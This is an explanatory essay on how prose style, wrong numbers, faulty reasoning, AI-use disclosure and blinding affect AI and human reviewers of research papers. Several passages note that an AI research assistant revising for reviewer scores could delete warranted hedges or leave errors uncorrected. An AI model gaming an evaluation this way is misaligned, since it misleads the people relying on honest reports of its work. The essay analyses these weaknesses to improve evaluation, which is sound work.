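Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that the citation gap persisted after the failed replications were published. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate and estimated that their citations fell by 14% on average. Both findings can be true, because a 14% decline may be too small to close the gap. If a failed paper receives 50 citations a year and a successful one 34, for example, the decline still leaves the failed paper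 ahead, with 43.

Citations are good evidence that researchers have noticed a paper and found it worth mentioning. An AI research assistant that produced surprising but fragile findings could score very well on citations.

### Complex prose and publication

For a long time, prose was a quick but imperfect guide for readers who couldn't check the science. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang et al., 2025, *Science*) is the largest test of how language models have changed this. The full dataset has 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before or without peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They come from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). The analysis of writing uses only the roughly 264,000 posted since the start of 2023.

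To identify AI-assisted papers, Kusumegi and colleagues took abstracts from 2022, before ChatGPT, and had GPT-3.5 rewrite them. They recorded how often each word appeared in the human and the rewritten sentences. For each later abstract, they then estimated the mixture that best explained its words:

probability of a sentence = (1 − α) × probability in human text + α × probability in AI text

Kusumegi and colleagues counted a preprint as AI-assisted if α, the estimated share of AI-modified sentences, was above 0.1. The estimates correlated at 0.64 with those of GPTZero, a commercial detector, but only at 0.15 to 0.30 with those of another academic method, so the labels are rough.

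They measured complexity with the Flesch Reading Ease score, turned upside down so that a higher number means harder text:

complexity = 1.015 × words per sentence + 84.6 × syllables per word − 206.835

Five more words per sentence add about 5 points to the score. Raising the average word length from 1.9 to 2.0 syllables adds 8.5, so an author who changes "use" to "utilize" throughout can raise the score a lot. Kusumegi and colleagues used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a proxy for a paper's quality.

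AI-assisted abstracts were more complex on all three servers. More complex abstracts were associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI use, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024.

The slopes are small. The table uses the regression coefficients from Kusumegi and colleagues to show how many percentage points the chance of publication changes when a paper with a 50% chance becomes 20 points more complex. The adjusted columns control for month of posting and field. The figures are approximate because the published coefficients are rounded.

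| Server | No AI detected | AI-assisted | No AI detected, adjusted | AI-assisted, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | +2.0 | −4.5 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| bioRxiv | +1.0 | −2.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| SSRN | +4.0 | −2.5 | +3.0 | −1.5 |

At ICLR, where ratings ran from 1 to 10, the same 20-point increase was associated with ratings about 0.1 higher for papers without signs of AI and about 0.06 lower for the others. Samples this large can make very small differences statistically significant. Even before 2023, this signal was too weak to screen individual papers well.

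The adjustment removes more than three-quarters of the AI-assisted slope on arXiv. Recent preprints had less time to reach a journal before the data ended, and fields differ in their vocabulary and publishing habits. The adjusted results are good evidence that the slopes differ between the two groups, but weaker evidence that the AI-assisted slope is below zero, because the adjusted models test the difference between the slopes, and a flat slope would also differ from a rising one.

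### Why cheap polish tells readers less

In economics, a costly signal is one that is harder for a weak candidate to produce than for a strong one. Fluent technical prose used to be roughly such a signal, because writing it took time and a command of the subject. A team that was careful with its sentences was probably also a bit more careful with its experiments.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all papers are good, and that 60% of the good papers and 30% of the weak ones have polished prose. A polished paper then has a 60/(60 + 30) = 67% chance of being good. If a language model raises both shares to 95%, that chance falls to 50%, the same as for a paper picked at random. Readers who still give credit for polish will overrate the weak papers. In the simple scoring model, the weight on presentation now adds less information about substance than it used to.

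Writing papers seems to take less effort now. After authors' first AI-assisted paper, their output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN, relative to similar authors. The increase was largest among those who probably found English hardest. On bioRxiv, it was 89% for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions and 40% for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Authors who choose to use AI may have been about to write more anyway, so these increases can't be attributed to AI alone.

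Kusumegi and colleagues report that the relationship between polish and quality reversed, whereas making polish easier to produce would, on its own, only flatten it. Polish becomes a bad sign only if weak papers have more of it than good ones. If good and weak papers were equally common, and 70% of the good ones and 90% of the weak ones were polished, a polished paper would have only a 44% chance of being good. This could happen if authors with weaker results relied more heavily on AI. Since AI raises complexity, the most complex abstracts in the AI-assisted group may be those with the most AI text.

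Another possibility is that reviewers recognized AI style and marked it down regardless of the science. Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI prose often disguises weak contributions, but they measure quality by the decisions of people who read that prose. The detector could also contribute to the pattern. It sorts papers by vocabulary, and the reversal is also mainly in vocabulary, appearing clearly for syllables per word but only weakly for sentence length. Kusumegi and colleagues state that they do not identify causes. Choosing between these explanations would require a measure of the research that doesn't depend on reading the abstract.

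### Complex writing and good writing

The pattern in human-written preprints can be consistent with the language-editing experiment, in which economists preferred papers that editors had made slightly simpler, because the preprint study compares different papers rather than two versions of the same one. Complex abstracts may do better because experienced researchers use precise technical terms, or because some subjects need longer words. Neither explanation implies that making a given abstract harder to read would help it.

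The Flesch formula also doesn't measure order, logic or emphasis. A clear abstract full of long chemical names gets a worse score than a muddled one written in short words. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication*, which analysed more than 37,000 papers on language technology from 2020 to 2024, found longer and more complex words in text modified by a language model. Yet the experts in the study found such text clearer, so an AI edit can raise measured complexity and still make a passage easier for specialists to follow.

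It is unclear how far the reversal applies to papers written in 2026, because the data end before reasoning models arrived and the detector was trained mainly to recognize GPT-3.5 prose. Kusumegi and colleagues expect that newer models could strengthen, change or even undo the pattern. A model that writes in plain words would weaken the link between AI use and complex writing, but it would not make polished prose any harder to produce. The loss of polish as a signal should therefore last longer than the reversal.

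## How AI reviewers respond when only the prose changes and when only the science changes

An AI reviewer can read twenty versions of the same paper without remembering the earlier ones, so it is much easier to experiment on than a human referee. Researchers have used this in two tests. In the first, they rewrite the prose and leave the science unchanged, as Feld's editors did with the economics papers. In the second, they leave the prose unchanged and damage the science, for example by making a reported result wrong. A reviewer that judged only substance would give the same score in the first test and a lower score in the second. The first test estimates the weight on presentation in the simple scoring model, and the second estimates the weight on substance.

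### Native English and confident English

*Style over Substance?* (Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) varied the prose of 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, half of them accepted and half rejected. A language model, Claude Opus 5, rewrote each paper in four ways. One version imitated the English of native speakers and another that of non-native speakers. Both were grammatical, but the native version had a wider vocabulary and more varied sentences. A third version sounded more confident, with more boosters and fewer hedges, and a fourth sounded less confident, with fewer boosters and more hedges. The instructions for all four were to keep the claims, numbers and citations the same. Six AI reviewers then read the versions one at a time and rated each from 1 to 10.

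Native style had little effect on scores. Depending on the reviewer, the native version scored higher 0.9 to 1.3 times as often as the non-native one, and none of the differences is significant. At least some reviewers could tell the two versions apart, though. When Vasu and colleagues told the reviewers to give substantial weight to writing style, in a separate run on 126 papers, GPT-5.5 preferred the native version 6.8 times as often as the non-native one. Under the normal instructions, four of the six reviewers gave the native version slightly better marks for clarity without changing its overall rating, which is roughly what a conference would want.

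The confidence of the writing affected all six reviewers. In the table, "hedged" means the low-confidence version, and a paper counts as accepted if its score is 5 or more.

| AI reviewer | Confident version preferred, relative to hedged | Mean score, hedged | Mean score, original | Mean score, confident | Accepted only if confident | Accepted only if hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.7 times as often | 3.48 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
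| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.0 times | 4.17 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.3 times | 4.52 | 5.29 | 4.74 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 6.0 times | 6.73 | 7.12 | 7.24 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 3.7 times | 7.71 | 8.02 | 8.02 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 2.9 times | 5.34 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 19.6% | 7.9% |

The ratios leave out ties, which were common. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the two versions the same score for 54% of papers, scored the confident version higher for 40%, and scored the hedged version higher for 6%. Its average scores for the two versions differed by only 0.4 points, but many decisions changed because the averages fell on either side of the acceptance threshold. Gemma 3 had a larger gap but accepted almost everything, so its decisions hardly changed.

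Some of the changed decisions are also noise. When Gemini 3.5 Flash reviewed the same paper repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 1.24 points, so its decision would often change between reviews of an unedited paper. The difference between the last two columns is therefore a better measure of the effect of style, at about 18 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Gemini.

### A penalty for hedging

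The preference for confident prose is mostly a dislike of hedged prose. Per 8,000 words, the original papers had about 12 hedges, the confident versions 6 and the hedged versions 109. Boosters varied much less, from about 15 in the originals to 26 in the confident versions and 6 in the hedged ones. The confident versions were therefore close to the originals, while the hedged versions were far from them.

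All six reviewers scored the hedged versions significantly below the originals. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above the originals, by about 0.1 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored the originals higher than the confident versions, Gemini by more than half a point. Making an ordinary machine learning paper sound more confident in this way would do little to raise its score with most of these reviewers and might lower it.

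The comparison with the originals is flawed because the rewriting rules also removed every reference to an appendix, and no reviewer saw the appendices. An original paper that mentions further results in an appendix might look better supported than its rewrite, or it might look incomplete. The comparison between confident and hedged versions doesn't have this problem, because neither version mentions an appendix.

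Vasu and colleagues also changed hedges and boosters separately for three of the reviewers. Adding hedges to the confident versions, up to 7 per 1,000 words, lowered the scores from all three. Removing the extra boosters significantly changed only Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores, which fell. Adding boosters to the hedged versions lowered the scores from all three, perhaps because a sentence that is both cautious and emphatic reads oddly. The reviewers therefore penalized hedges consistently but did not generally reward boosters.

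### Does a hedge change the claim?

If adding hedges weakened a paper's claims, the experiment changed the substance as well as the style, and a lower score might be fair. Vasu and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the rewriting model to keep the strength and scope of every claim. But authors usually hedge for a reason, and the reviewers could not know that the model had added the hedges.

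Vasu and colleagues give examples from rewrites of their own paper that show how hard the instruction is to follow. The original states that changes of decision "are largely balanced" between two versions. In the hedged rewrite they "appear to be largely balanced", but this is a simple count, which authors would normally hedge only if they doubted it. The confident rewrites changed some claims too. The requirement that a rewrite "should preserve the scientific content" became a statement that it does, and papers that "differ" in content became papers that "invariably differ".

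On an automated measure of factual consistency, which runs from 0 to 1, the confident versions scored 0.965 and the hedged ones 0.895. Removing hedges and boosters raised the hedged versions' score to 0.935, so hedging accounts for some of the gap. The measure can't show whether a particular "may" changed what a paper claimed.

The separate ratings for soundness and significance help a little in interpreting the reviewers' preference. All six favoured the confident version on soundness, significance and evidence. If they had only judged the hedged claims to be weaker, they would have rated the hedged version lower for significance but higher for soundness, because the same evidence supports a weaker claim better than a stronger one. They seem to have treated confidence as a sign of good science. A more charitable reading is that they took the hedges as a hint of known but unreported problems.

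On either reading, the penalty is a problem for anyone who uses an AI reviewer to compare AI research assistants. An assistant that reports its doubts will tend to score below one that ran the same experiments but left the doubts out. If an assistant revises its drafts to raise its score, it has an incentive to delete hedges, including those the evidence requires. This incentive is probably weak when a paper has only a dozen hedges and stronger when it has many more.

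### Automated rewriting

AI reviewers usually give a paper a higher score after a language model rewrites it more freely. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had models rewrite 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers without adding any experiments. Scores from AI reviewers rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and the increase was significant in nearly all of the 24 combinations of rewriting and reviewing conditions. In raw points, this is about as large as the 0.4-point increase in the economists' scores after editing by two professional editors, although the scales and the spread of scores differ.

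Yet these rewrites contained more hedges than the originals. This is compatible with the penalty for hedging because the rewriting changed many things at once. The other changes, including more emphasis words such as "strong" and "robust" and possibly clearer prose, could easily have outweighed a few more uses of "may". Vasu and colleagues' targeted edits are better evidence about hedges because they left the rest of the text nearly alone. Reviewers probably penalize a hedge on a side remark less than one on the main result, but neither experiment compared them.

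Some of the edits went beyond style, and Baumann and colleagues found that the more substantive ones were mostly inventions, such as interpretations that the experiments did not support. Those edits made the reported science worse, but the average score still rose. The rise doesn't isolate the effect of prose, but it certainly doesn't reflect better research. GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did. Both rewriting models were GPT models, so the GPT reviewers may have favoured text like their own.

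*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller effect when a model polished human-written papers paragraph by paragraph and kept the reported results. Polishing 40% of the text raised the average score from 5.69 to 5.94. The study's simulated conference accepted papers with an average score of 6, so a gain of this size could matter for many borderline papers.

In another experiment, a model revised low-scoring papers in response to AI reviews, and the average score of the human-written ones rose by 0.26 to 0.30 points. Part of that rise may be luck, because papers chosen for their low scores include some that got an unusually harsh review, and those would tend to score higher the second time even without revision.

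A check by human annotators gives another reason for doubt. In 22 pairs of original and revised papers, they examined 230 complaints that the AI reviewers had made about the original but not about the revision. Of these, 56 were about things that rewriting could not supply, such as new baselines. The revisions had addressed 81 of the other 174. Li and colleagues take this as support for the higher scores, but nearly two-thirds of the 230 dropped complaints were about problems that the revisions had not fixed. More fluent text may have hidden some of these problems, or the reviewers may have raised different points on another reading.

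### Long sentences and unwelcome findings

AI reviewers may also favour complex writing, though the evidence is correlational. In *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) had three ChatGPT models score the titles and abstracts of 99,277 articles from the Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment of British universities, and averaged the scores. In many fields, longer and more complex abstracts tended to get higher scores, and the link was stronger for ChatGPT than for experts. For 500 articles in clinical medicine, the number of words per sentence correlated at 0.306 with ChatGPT's scores and 0.150 with expert scores.

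The expert scores for those 500 articles are Thelwall's own estimates, because the official scores for individual articles no longer exist. For the full dataset, Kousha and Thelwall used the average score of the department that submitted each article. That average hides differences between articles, which would weaken any correlation with expert judgement even if the experts liked long sentences as much as ChatGPT did. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates the difference between the model and the experts. Long sentences may also contain more detail about the research, which an evaluator who sees only the abstract has good reason to value.

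The native and non-native rewrites are a weak test of whether complexity itself raises scores, because they differed very little in complexity. By the Gunning Fog index, the native versions required about 0.6 more years of schooling to read, which is about as large as the change Feld's editors made in the other direction. Overall ratings were no different between the two versions, but much more complicated prose could still have an effect.

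AI reviewers also seem to undervalue papers about the limitations of AI models, such as bias audits and failure analyses. Li and colleagues matched such papers with papers that proposed new methods and had received the same score from human reviewers. Three AI reviewers rated the papers about limitations 0.31 to 0.48 points lower on average. The two groups differ in substance, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of prose, but it suggests that the penalty for hedging may be part of a wider preference for positive-sounding research. Li and colleagues suspect that the training that makes models agreeable is responsible, but they did not test this.

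An assistant that shows why a popular method fails could therefore score below one that proposes a slightly better method, even when human experts think the two papers are equally good. Style normalization would not remove this, because the difference comes from what the papers are about.

### Wrong numbers in the same prose

In the second kind of test, researchers damage the science while changing as few words as possible. In *PaperAnchor*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) did this with 60 papers that appeared online after the reviewing models' training data ended. In one version of each paper, they changed a single reported result in the text by a few points, so that it contradicted the rest of the paper. In other versions, they changed five such numbers, deleted those five numbers, or deleted the experiments section and all the tables. Three Claude models estimated each paper's percentile among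 all submissions to a conference.

The table shows how many points each change lowered the score on average. The last row gives the typical difference between two reviews of the same unchanged paper.

| Change to the paper | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong number | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Five wrong numbers | 2.6 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| The same five numbers deleted | 0.8 | −0.3 | 1.1 |
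| Experiments section and all tables removed | 0.1 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| No change (difference between two reviews) | 4.8 | 3.8 | 2.0 |

The reviewers noticed the errors. More than 90% of the reviews of papers with five wrong numbers quoted at least one of them, compared with roughly 10% of the reviews of clean papers, where a match was a coincidence. Scores fell by an average of 1.6 to 3.3 points, and the drop was statistically significant for all three models. But for Haiku and Sonnet, it was smaller than the difference between two reviews of an unchanged paper, so you couldn't tell from one paper's score that its numbers were wrong.

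A small drop may be reasonable, because the correct values could still be found elsewhere in the paper and the authors could fix five slips in an hour. A human referee might list them as minor corrections. Nguyen and Bagci did not test human referees, so there is no human figure for comparison.

The weak response to the version without any evidence is harder to excuse, because a machine learning paper that claims better results but has no experiments section or tables should score much lower. Haiku's average score did not change, and even Opus deducted only about 6 points.

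This result also made the study's main planned test inconclusive. It was a test of whether five wrong numbers lower a reviewer's score as much as five missing ones. Nguyen and Bagci had decided in advance to count a reviewer only if removing the evidence lowered its score by at least 10 points. None of the three met that standard, which is arguably more informative than the test's result would have been.

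The reviewers did much better when they compared two versions side by side. In a pilot, they preferred the clean paper to the one with five wrong numbers in 88 to 94% of comparisons. They could therefore detect the errors and count them against a paper in a direct comparison. When they scored a paper on its own, they did not lower the score for the errors they noticed. An evaluator who uses AI reviewers would therefore learn more from the text of the reviews, or from paired comparisons, than from the scores alone.

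Correcting errors affected review scores as little as introducing them did. In another part of the study, an AI writer revised 24 papers in which Nguyen and Bagci had planted errors. The revised papers still had about three planted errors each when nothing checked the numbers, and none when an automatic check ran after every edit. Both groups averaged 27.0 out of 100 in a fresh AI review. An assistant that revises for such a score therefore has almost no incentive to get its numbers right.

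### Comparing the two penalties

The prose and the number experiments used different models and different scales. A rough way to compare them is to divide each average drop by the standard deviation of a reviewer's scores when it reads the same paper again. In these units, the hedged version scored 0.2 to 1.0 below the confident one, depending on the reviewer. Five wrong numbers cost 0.5 to 1.8. (The second range assumes that repeated scores follow a bell curve.)

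The ranges overlap, and AI reviewers respond to both style and errors by similar, fairly small amounts. But a reviewer that judged substance should react far more strongly to five false results than to hedging. Opus 5.5 comes closest to this, with the figure of 1.8, but Vasu and colleagues did not test how it reacts to hedging. Larger or newer models may well be better at lowering their scores for errors, but three models from one company are too few to establish that.

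### Faulty reasoning

A wrong number that contradicts a table is a fairly easy error to find. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested whether AI reviewers notice when a paper's conclusions no longer follow from its results. They started from 133 accepted papers on AI and language technology and had a language model damage the reasoning in one of three places:

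- **The main finding.** A claim that two things are correlated became a claim that one causes the other, for example, or a condition on the claim disappeared.
- **A conclusion.** The model added a result that no experiment supported, such as a further improvement of 7%.
- **A result.** The model weakened or reversed a number, so that the conclusion drawn from it no longer held.

For comparison, Dycke and Gurevych made harmless edits to the same papers, such as switching between British and American spelling, turning active sentences into passive ones or adding typing errors. In total, there were 391 damaged and 540 harmless versions. Twelve AI reviewing systems reviewed the originals and the edited versions. The researchers then compared the reviews by overall score, share of positive comments and number of comments about matters such as experiments and results.

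None of the systems reacted significantly more to the damage than to the harmless edits on any of the three measures. To check that their method could detect a reaction, Dycke and Gurevych simulated a reviewer that always mentioned the flaw and lowered its score. The method detected this easily. Averaged over the three measures, the simulated reviewer's extra reaction to damage was 1.7 times the ordinary variation caused by harmless edits. The largest figure for a real system was 0.13, about 7% of the simulated reaction, and some of it may be chance.

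The harmless edits, by contrast, changed the reviews a lot. Only 27 to 57% of the points overlapped between reviews of the original and reviews of a harmlessly edited version, depending on the system. Most of this difference is probably instability, since the edits did not push the scores in any consistent direction. That instability would also make a real reaction to damage harder to see.

Some of the planted flaws were subtle. One edit changed a claim that a method outperformed earlier methods of its kind to a claim that it outperformed "all existing models". Many human referees would miss that, but Dycke and Gurevych did not test any. Three researchers who checked a sample judged that 90% of the edits damaged a paper's soundness, but they often disagreed about individual cases.

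The systems also used models that were old by late 2026, such as GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. In Nguyen and Bagci's test, the newer Claude models nearly always quoted at least one of the five wrong numbers, so current reviewers might also catch more faulty reasoning. The two results are hard to compare, though, because finding a contradiction between two numbers requires less thought than seeing that a causal claim rests on a correlation. Dycke and Gurevych make a similar point about an earlier study in which GPT-4o-mini found around 40% of the errors. They argue that many of those errors required recalling a fact rather than following an argument.

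More generally, unsound papers can pass AI review.

### Agreement with human reviewers

The best evidence in favour of AI reviewers is that their scores agree to some extent with human scores. Vasu and colleagues measured how close each reviewer came to the average of the human reviewers on the 504 original ICLR papers, with 1 as a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.88, which was closer than a human reviewer compared with the other humans, who scored 0.84.

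A reviewer that stays near the middle of the scale does well on this measure because its scores are never far from the average. Telling good papers from bad ones is harder. Given one random accepted paper and one random rejected paper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores the accepted one higher about 71% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing.

Other estimates vary widely. Li and colleagues found correlations of 0.40 to 0.59 between AI and human scores, and their best model predicted 80% of ICLR decisions correctly. But they left out borderline cases by using rejected papers with human scores of 1 to 4 and accepted papers with scores of 6 to 9. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.15, though this is close to the 0.19 that Arbuzov and colleagues estimate between two human ratings of the same ICLR paper.

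In Baumann and colleagues' test, AI reviewers agreed with one another (their scores correlated at 0.49) much more than with humans. They may have been agreeing about the science, the prose or both.

Baumann and colleagues also compared human and AI-written reviews in the actual ICLR 2026 process. Using 8,015 papers that had at least one of each, they repeated the test of ranking an accepted paper against a rejected one. The average human score ranked the pair correctly 82% of the time, and the average AI score 71%. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the humans, because most of these papers probably had more human reviews than AI ones, and averaging more scores reduces noise. The people who made the decisions may also have given less weight to reviews that looked machine-written.

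An AI reviewer can agree with humans and still be influenced by style. Vasu and colleagues tested six models and compared the scores of three of them with human scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the human scores best of those three, but it had the strongest preference for confident prose of all six.

### Textual patterns that track soundness

A judge who sees only a paper's text can still learn something about the science. In *Science or Slop?*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured six patterns that run through a whole paper and that they consider signs of broken reasoning. One is the share of tables, figures and sections that no other section refers to. Others include sentences that repeat earlier sections, citations that don't explain how the cited work is related, and tables of results without any concrete examples.

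Oh and colleagues designed these measures to distinguish AI-generated papers from human-written ones on the same problem, and the measures did so in 86% of pairs. ICLR papers with more of the patterns also received lower human ratings for soundness and contribution as well as for presentation. In every year from 2017 to 2025, the patterns separated rejected from accepted papers better than chance. AI-text detectors, which look at word choice, did worse than chance in most of the same comparisons.

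Some surface features of a paper also reflect its substance. A table that no section refers to may be there because nobody worked out what it proves. A lack of concrete examples is partly a gap in the reported evidence, so it is as much a matter of substance as of presentation. An AI reviewer would therefore have some basis for weighing these features in its score.

But the human ratings of soundness are not ground truth. A referee may mark a repetitive, disconnected paper down for soundness because it was tiring to read, so the correlation doesn't show how much of the link comes from the science.

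The patterns also lose their value once someone edits a paper to remove them. When Oh and colleagues gave a language model the definitions of the patterns and told it where they occurred, the pattern scores improved, but the reasoning often did not. In one paper, the model deleted a repeated sentence along with its four citations, which removed the credit to earlier work. In another, it filled the conclusion with references to three sections, three tables and two figures, most of which only pointed to other parts of the paper.

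## What blinding hides from judges and what it leaves visible

Reviewers respond to a paper's prose, and they may also respond to what they know about its source. Blinding means hiding from judges who or what produced a text, or which condition of an experiment it came from. An evaluator can hide four things:

- Hiding the author's identity stops judges from rewarding a famous name or marking down an unknown one. For an AI research assistant, the identity includes the name of the system and its developer.
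- Hiding whether the author used AI keeps the judges' general opinion of AI out of the score.
- Hiding the experimental condition, such as whether a team worked with the assistant, stops judges from favouring the group they hope will win.
- Hiding the hypothesis stops judges from looking harder than usual at whatever the study is about, or from giving the answers they think the researchers want.

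A study can hide only some facts from its judges. In the language-editing experiment, the economists didn't know which condition a paper was in or what the hypothesis was. When a study compares two AI research assistants, every paper involves AI, so hiding AI use achieves little, and it matters most to hide which assistant was used.

### Famous and unknown authors

The clearest evidence about names comes from one finance manuscript, written by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known young researcher. For *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) sent the manuscript to reviewers with only Smith's name, only Inoua's name or no name. The share of reviewers who recommended rejection was 23% with Smith's name, 48% with no name and 65% with Inoua's name.

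The reviewers behind the three rejection figures had all received an invitation without a name, so the gap can't be due to a Nobel laureate's name attracting friendlier reviewers. Naming Smith in the invitation might have had that effect. Huber, Inoua and colleagues report in *Association Between Author Prominence and Peer Reviewers' Willingness to Review* that 38.5% of those who answered an invitation naming Smith accepted it, compared with 28.5% for Inoua. Chance is also an unlikely explanation for the gap, with about 100 reports in each group. But all the reports were on a single paper, and few authors are as famous as Smith.

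*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) covers a whole conference on web search and data mining. Two of each paper's four reviewers saw the authors' names and affiliations, and the other two did not. Seeing this information multiplied the odds of a positive recommendation by 1.63 for papers by famous authors, 1.58 for papers from top universities and 2.10 for papers from top companies. A paper with an even chance with a blinded reviewer would then have a 62%, 61% or 68% chance, respectively. Reviewers could bid for papers, so some of the effect may come from differences in which papers they reviewed. Those who saw the names and affiliations bid for 22% fewer papers and preferred papers from top institutions.

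Hiding names also has drawbacks. Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) describes research in which blinding reduced prestige bias less than one might hope and made reviewers of the same paper disagree more. I would not count the disagreement against blinding, since reviewers who all see the same famous name may agree for that reason alone, but it may mean that a blinded trial needs more judges per paper. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a field experiment with 530 conference submissions, found that reviewers who saw the names favoured more senior authors. The top-rated submissions from blinded and unblinded reviewers overlapped by only 40%, though some of that difference is ordinary noise.

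### Papers with an AI label

In the cleanest experiment on AI use, *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 and changed only the statement of AI use that the conference requires. Six AI reviewers then rated the papers from 0 to 10.

Statements that AI had helped with the writing, the code or the research did not significantly change scores compared with a statement that the authors had used no AI. The average changes ranged from −0.07 to +0.13 points. The table shows the average change for two stronger statements: that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments and drafted the paper while the authors reviewed each step, and that AI had done everything. Five of the reviewers are language models, which gave their scores either directly or after writing a review. Jev is a model that returns probabilities instead of text,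 and its figures are for its most likely rating.

| AI reviewer | AI agent, score only | AI agent, after a review | All AI, score only | All AI, after a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.45 | −0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.19 | −0.13 | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.14 | −0.03 | −4.12 | −0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.09 | +0.03 | −0.42 | −0.47 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.48 | −0.32 | −0.52 | −0.43 |
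| Jev | −0.11 | – | −2.42 | – |

All six reviewers significantly penalized papers that AI had supposedly written alone, but only Sonnet, Argon and Jev significantly penalized the agent. Writing a review first usually reduced the penalty, so an evaluator who can't hide the statement could at least ask for the review before the score.

Leysen and colleagues also simulated a conference in which one AI reviewer accepts its top 27.4% of papers. Among reviewers that showed a clear effect, the share of accepted papers that lost their place was 8 to 18 percentage points higher when the agent was disclosed than it would have been from a second review alone. The experiment used only one wording for each level of AI use. The "all AI" statement also omitted the usual sentence in which the authors take responsibility, which may account for part of its penalty.

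A trial of an AI research assistant is supposed to find out how good its experiments are. A judge who marks them down in advance because an AI ran them has assumed part of the answer, though one could argue that such experiments deserve more doubt.

There is less evidence on human judges. Leysen and colleagues know of no study that tests whether such a statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating of a paper. They cite an experiment in which readers rated news articles slightly lower when the articles included a line saying that AI tools had helped.

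In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) gave 69 people with machine learning expertise abstracts written by humans, written by a language model, or written by humans and edited by a model. About half of the readers were told the source of each abstract, and the rest had to guess it. On a scale from −2 to 2, average trust in the AI abstracts was almost the same with the source known (0.54) as without (0.51). Knowing the source raised trust in the human abstracts from 0.38 to 0.78 and in the edited abstracts from 0.28 to 0.83. The AI abstracts therefore ranked first in trust among readers who didn't know the source and last among those who did. With about 35 readers in each group, this difference in ranking could be due to chance.

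*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) suggests, based on the same experiment, that readers without a disclosure speculate about where a text came from instead of judging its quality. This may explain why disclosure raised trust, though having to guess the source probably encouraged the speculation. Hiding AI use can therefore leave judges suspicious of every paper, which is fairer to the AI-written ones, but the judges still care whether AI was used.

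### Blind judges still read the prose

In the simple scoring model, blinding removes the part of a judge's bias that depends on the source but doesn't change the weight on presentation. The economists gave the edited papers higher ratings without knowing about the editing, and the AI reviewers in Baumann and colleagues' experiment did the same for automated rewrites. Even in a perfectly blinded trial, then, judges can rate an assistant's science as better when only its writing has improved.

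The prose can also reveal the source. In 2026, the NeurIPS track for position papers required people to write most of the final text themselves. After analysing the submissions, the organizers decided to reject some without review and to request evidence of substantial human engagement for another 123 (12.7%). Human authors can be recognizable too. Tomkins and colleagues cite software that identified who wrote anonymized papers with 40 to 50% accuracy, and with 80% accuracy when the author had at least 100 earlier papers.

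The harm from such a leak depends on how often judges guess correctly. Suppose they take d points off every paper that they believe an AI wrote. In a comparison of AI-written and human-written papers, the AI papers then unfairly lose:

d × (share of AI papers that judges suspect − share of human papers that judges suspect)

If judges deduct 0.5 points from each paper they suspect is AI-written, and they suspect 70% of the AI papers and 30% of the human ones, the AI papers lose an average of 0.2 points relative to the human ones. If they suspect 40% of both, the deductions cancel out on average and only add noise to the comparison.

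### Asking judges to guess

An evaluator can test whether blinding worked by asking each judge to guess where each paper came from, then comparing the judges' accuracy with chance. The evaluator should ask only after all the scores are in, because the question makes judges think about the source.

Chance accuracy is 50% with two equally common conditions and 33% with three. If one condition is rare, raw accuracy is misleading. At a workshop where 3 of 43 papers come from an AI system, a reviewer who calls every paper human-written is right 93% of the time. Averaging the success rates on AI and human papers is better, and gives this reviewer 50%.

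The readers in Akpinar and colleagues' experiment who did not know the source made 98 guesses:

| True source | Guessed AI | Guessed human | Guessed human, edited by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3 | 20 | 10 |
| Human | 3 | 14 | 15 |
| Human, edited by AI | 4 | 11 | 18 |

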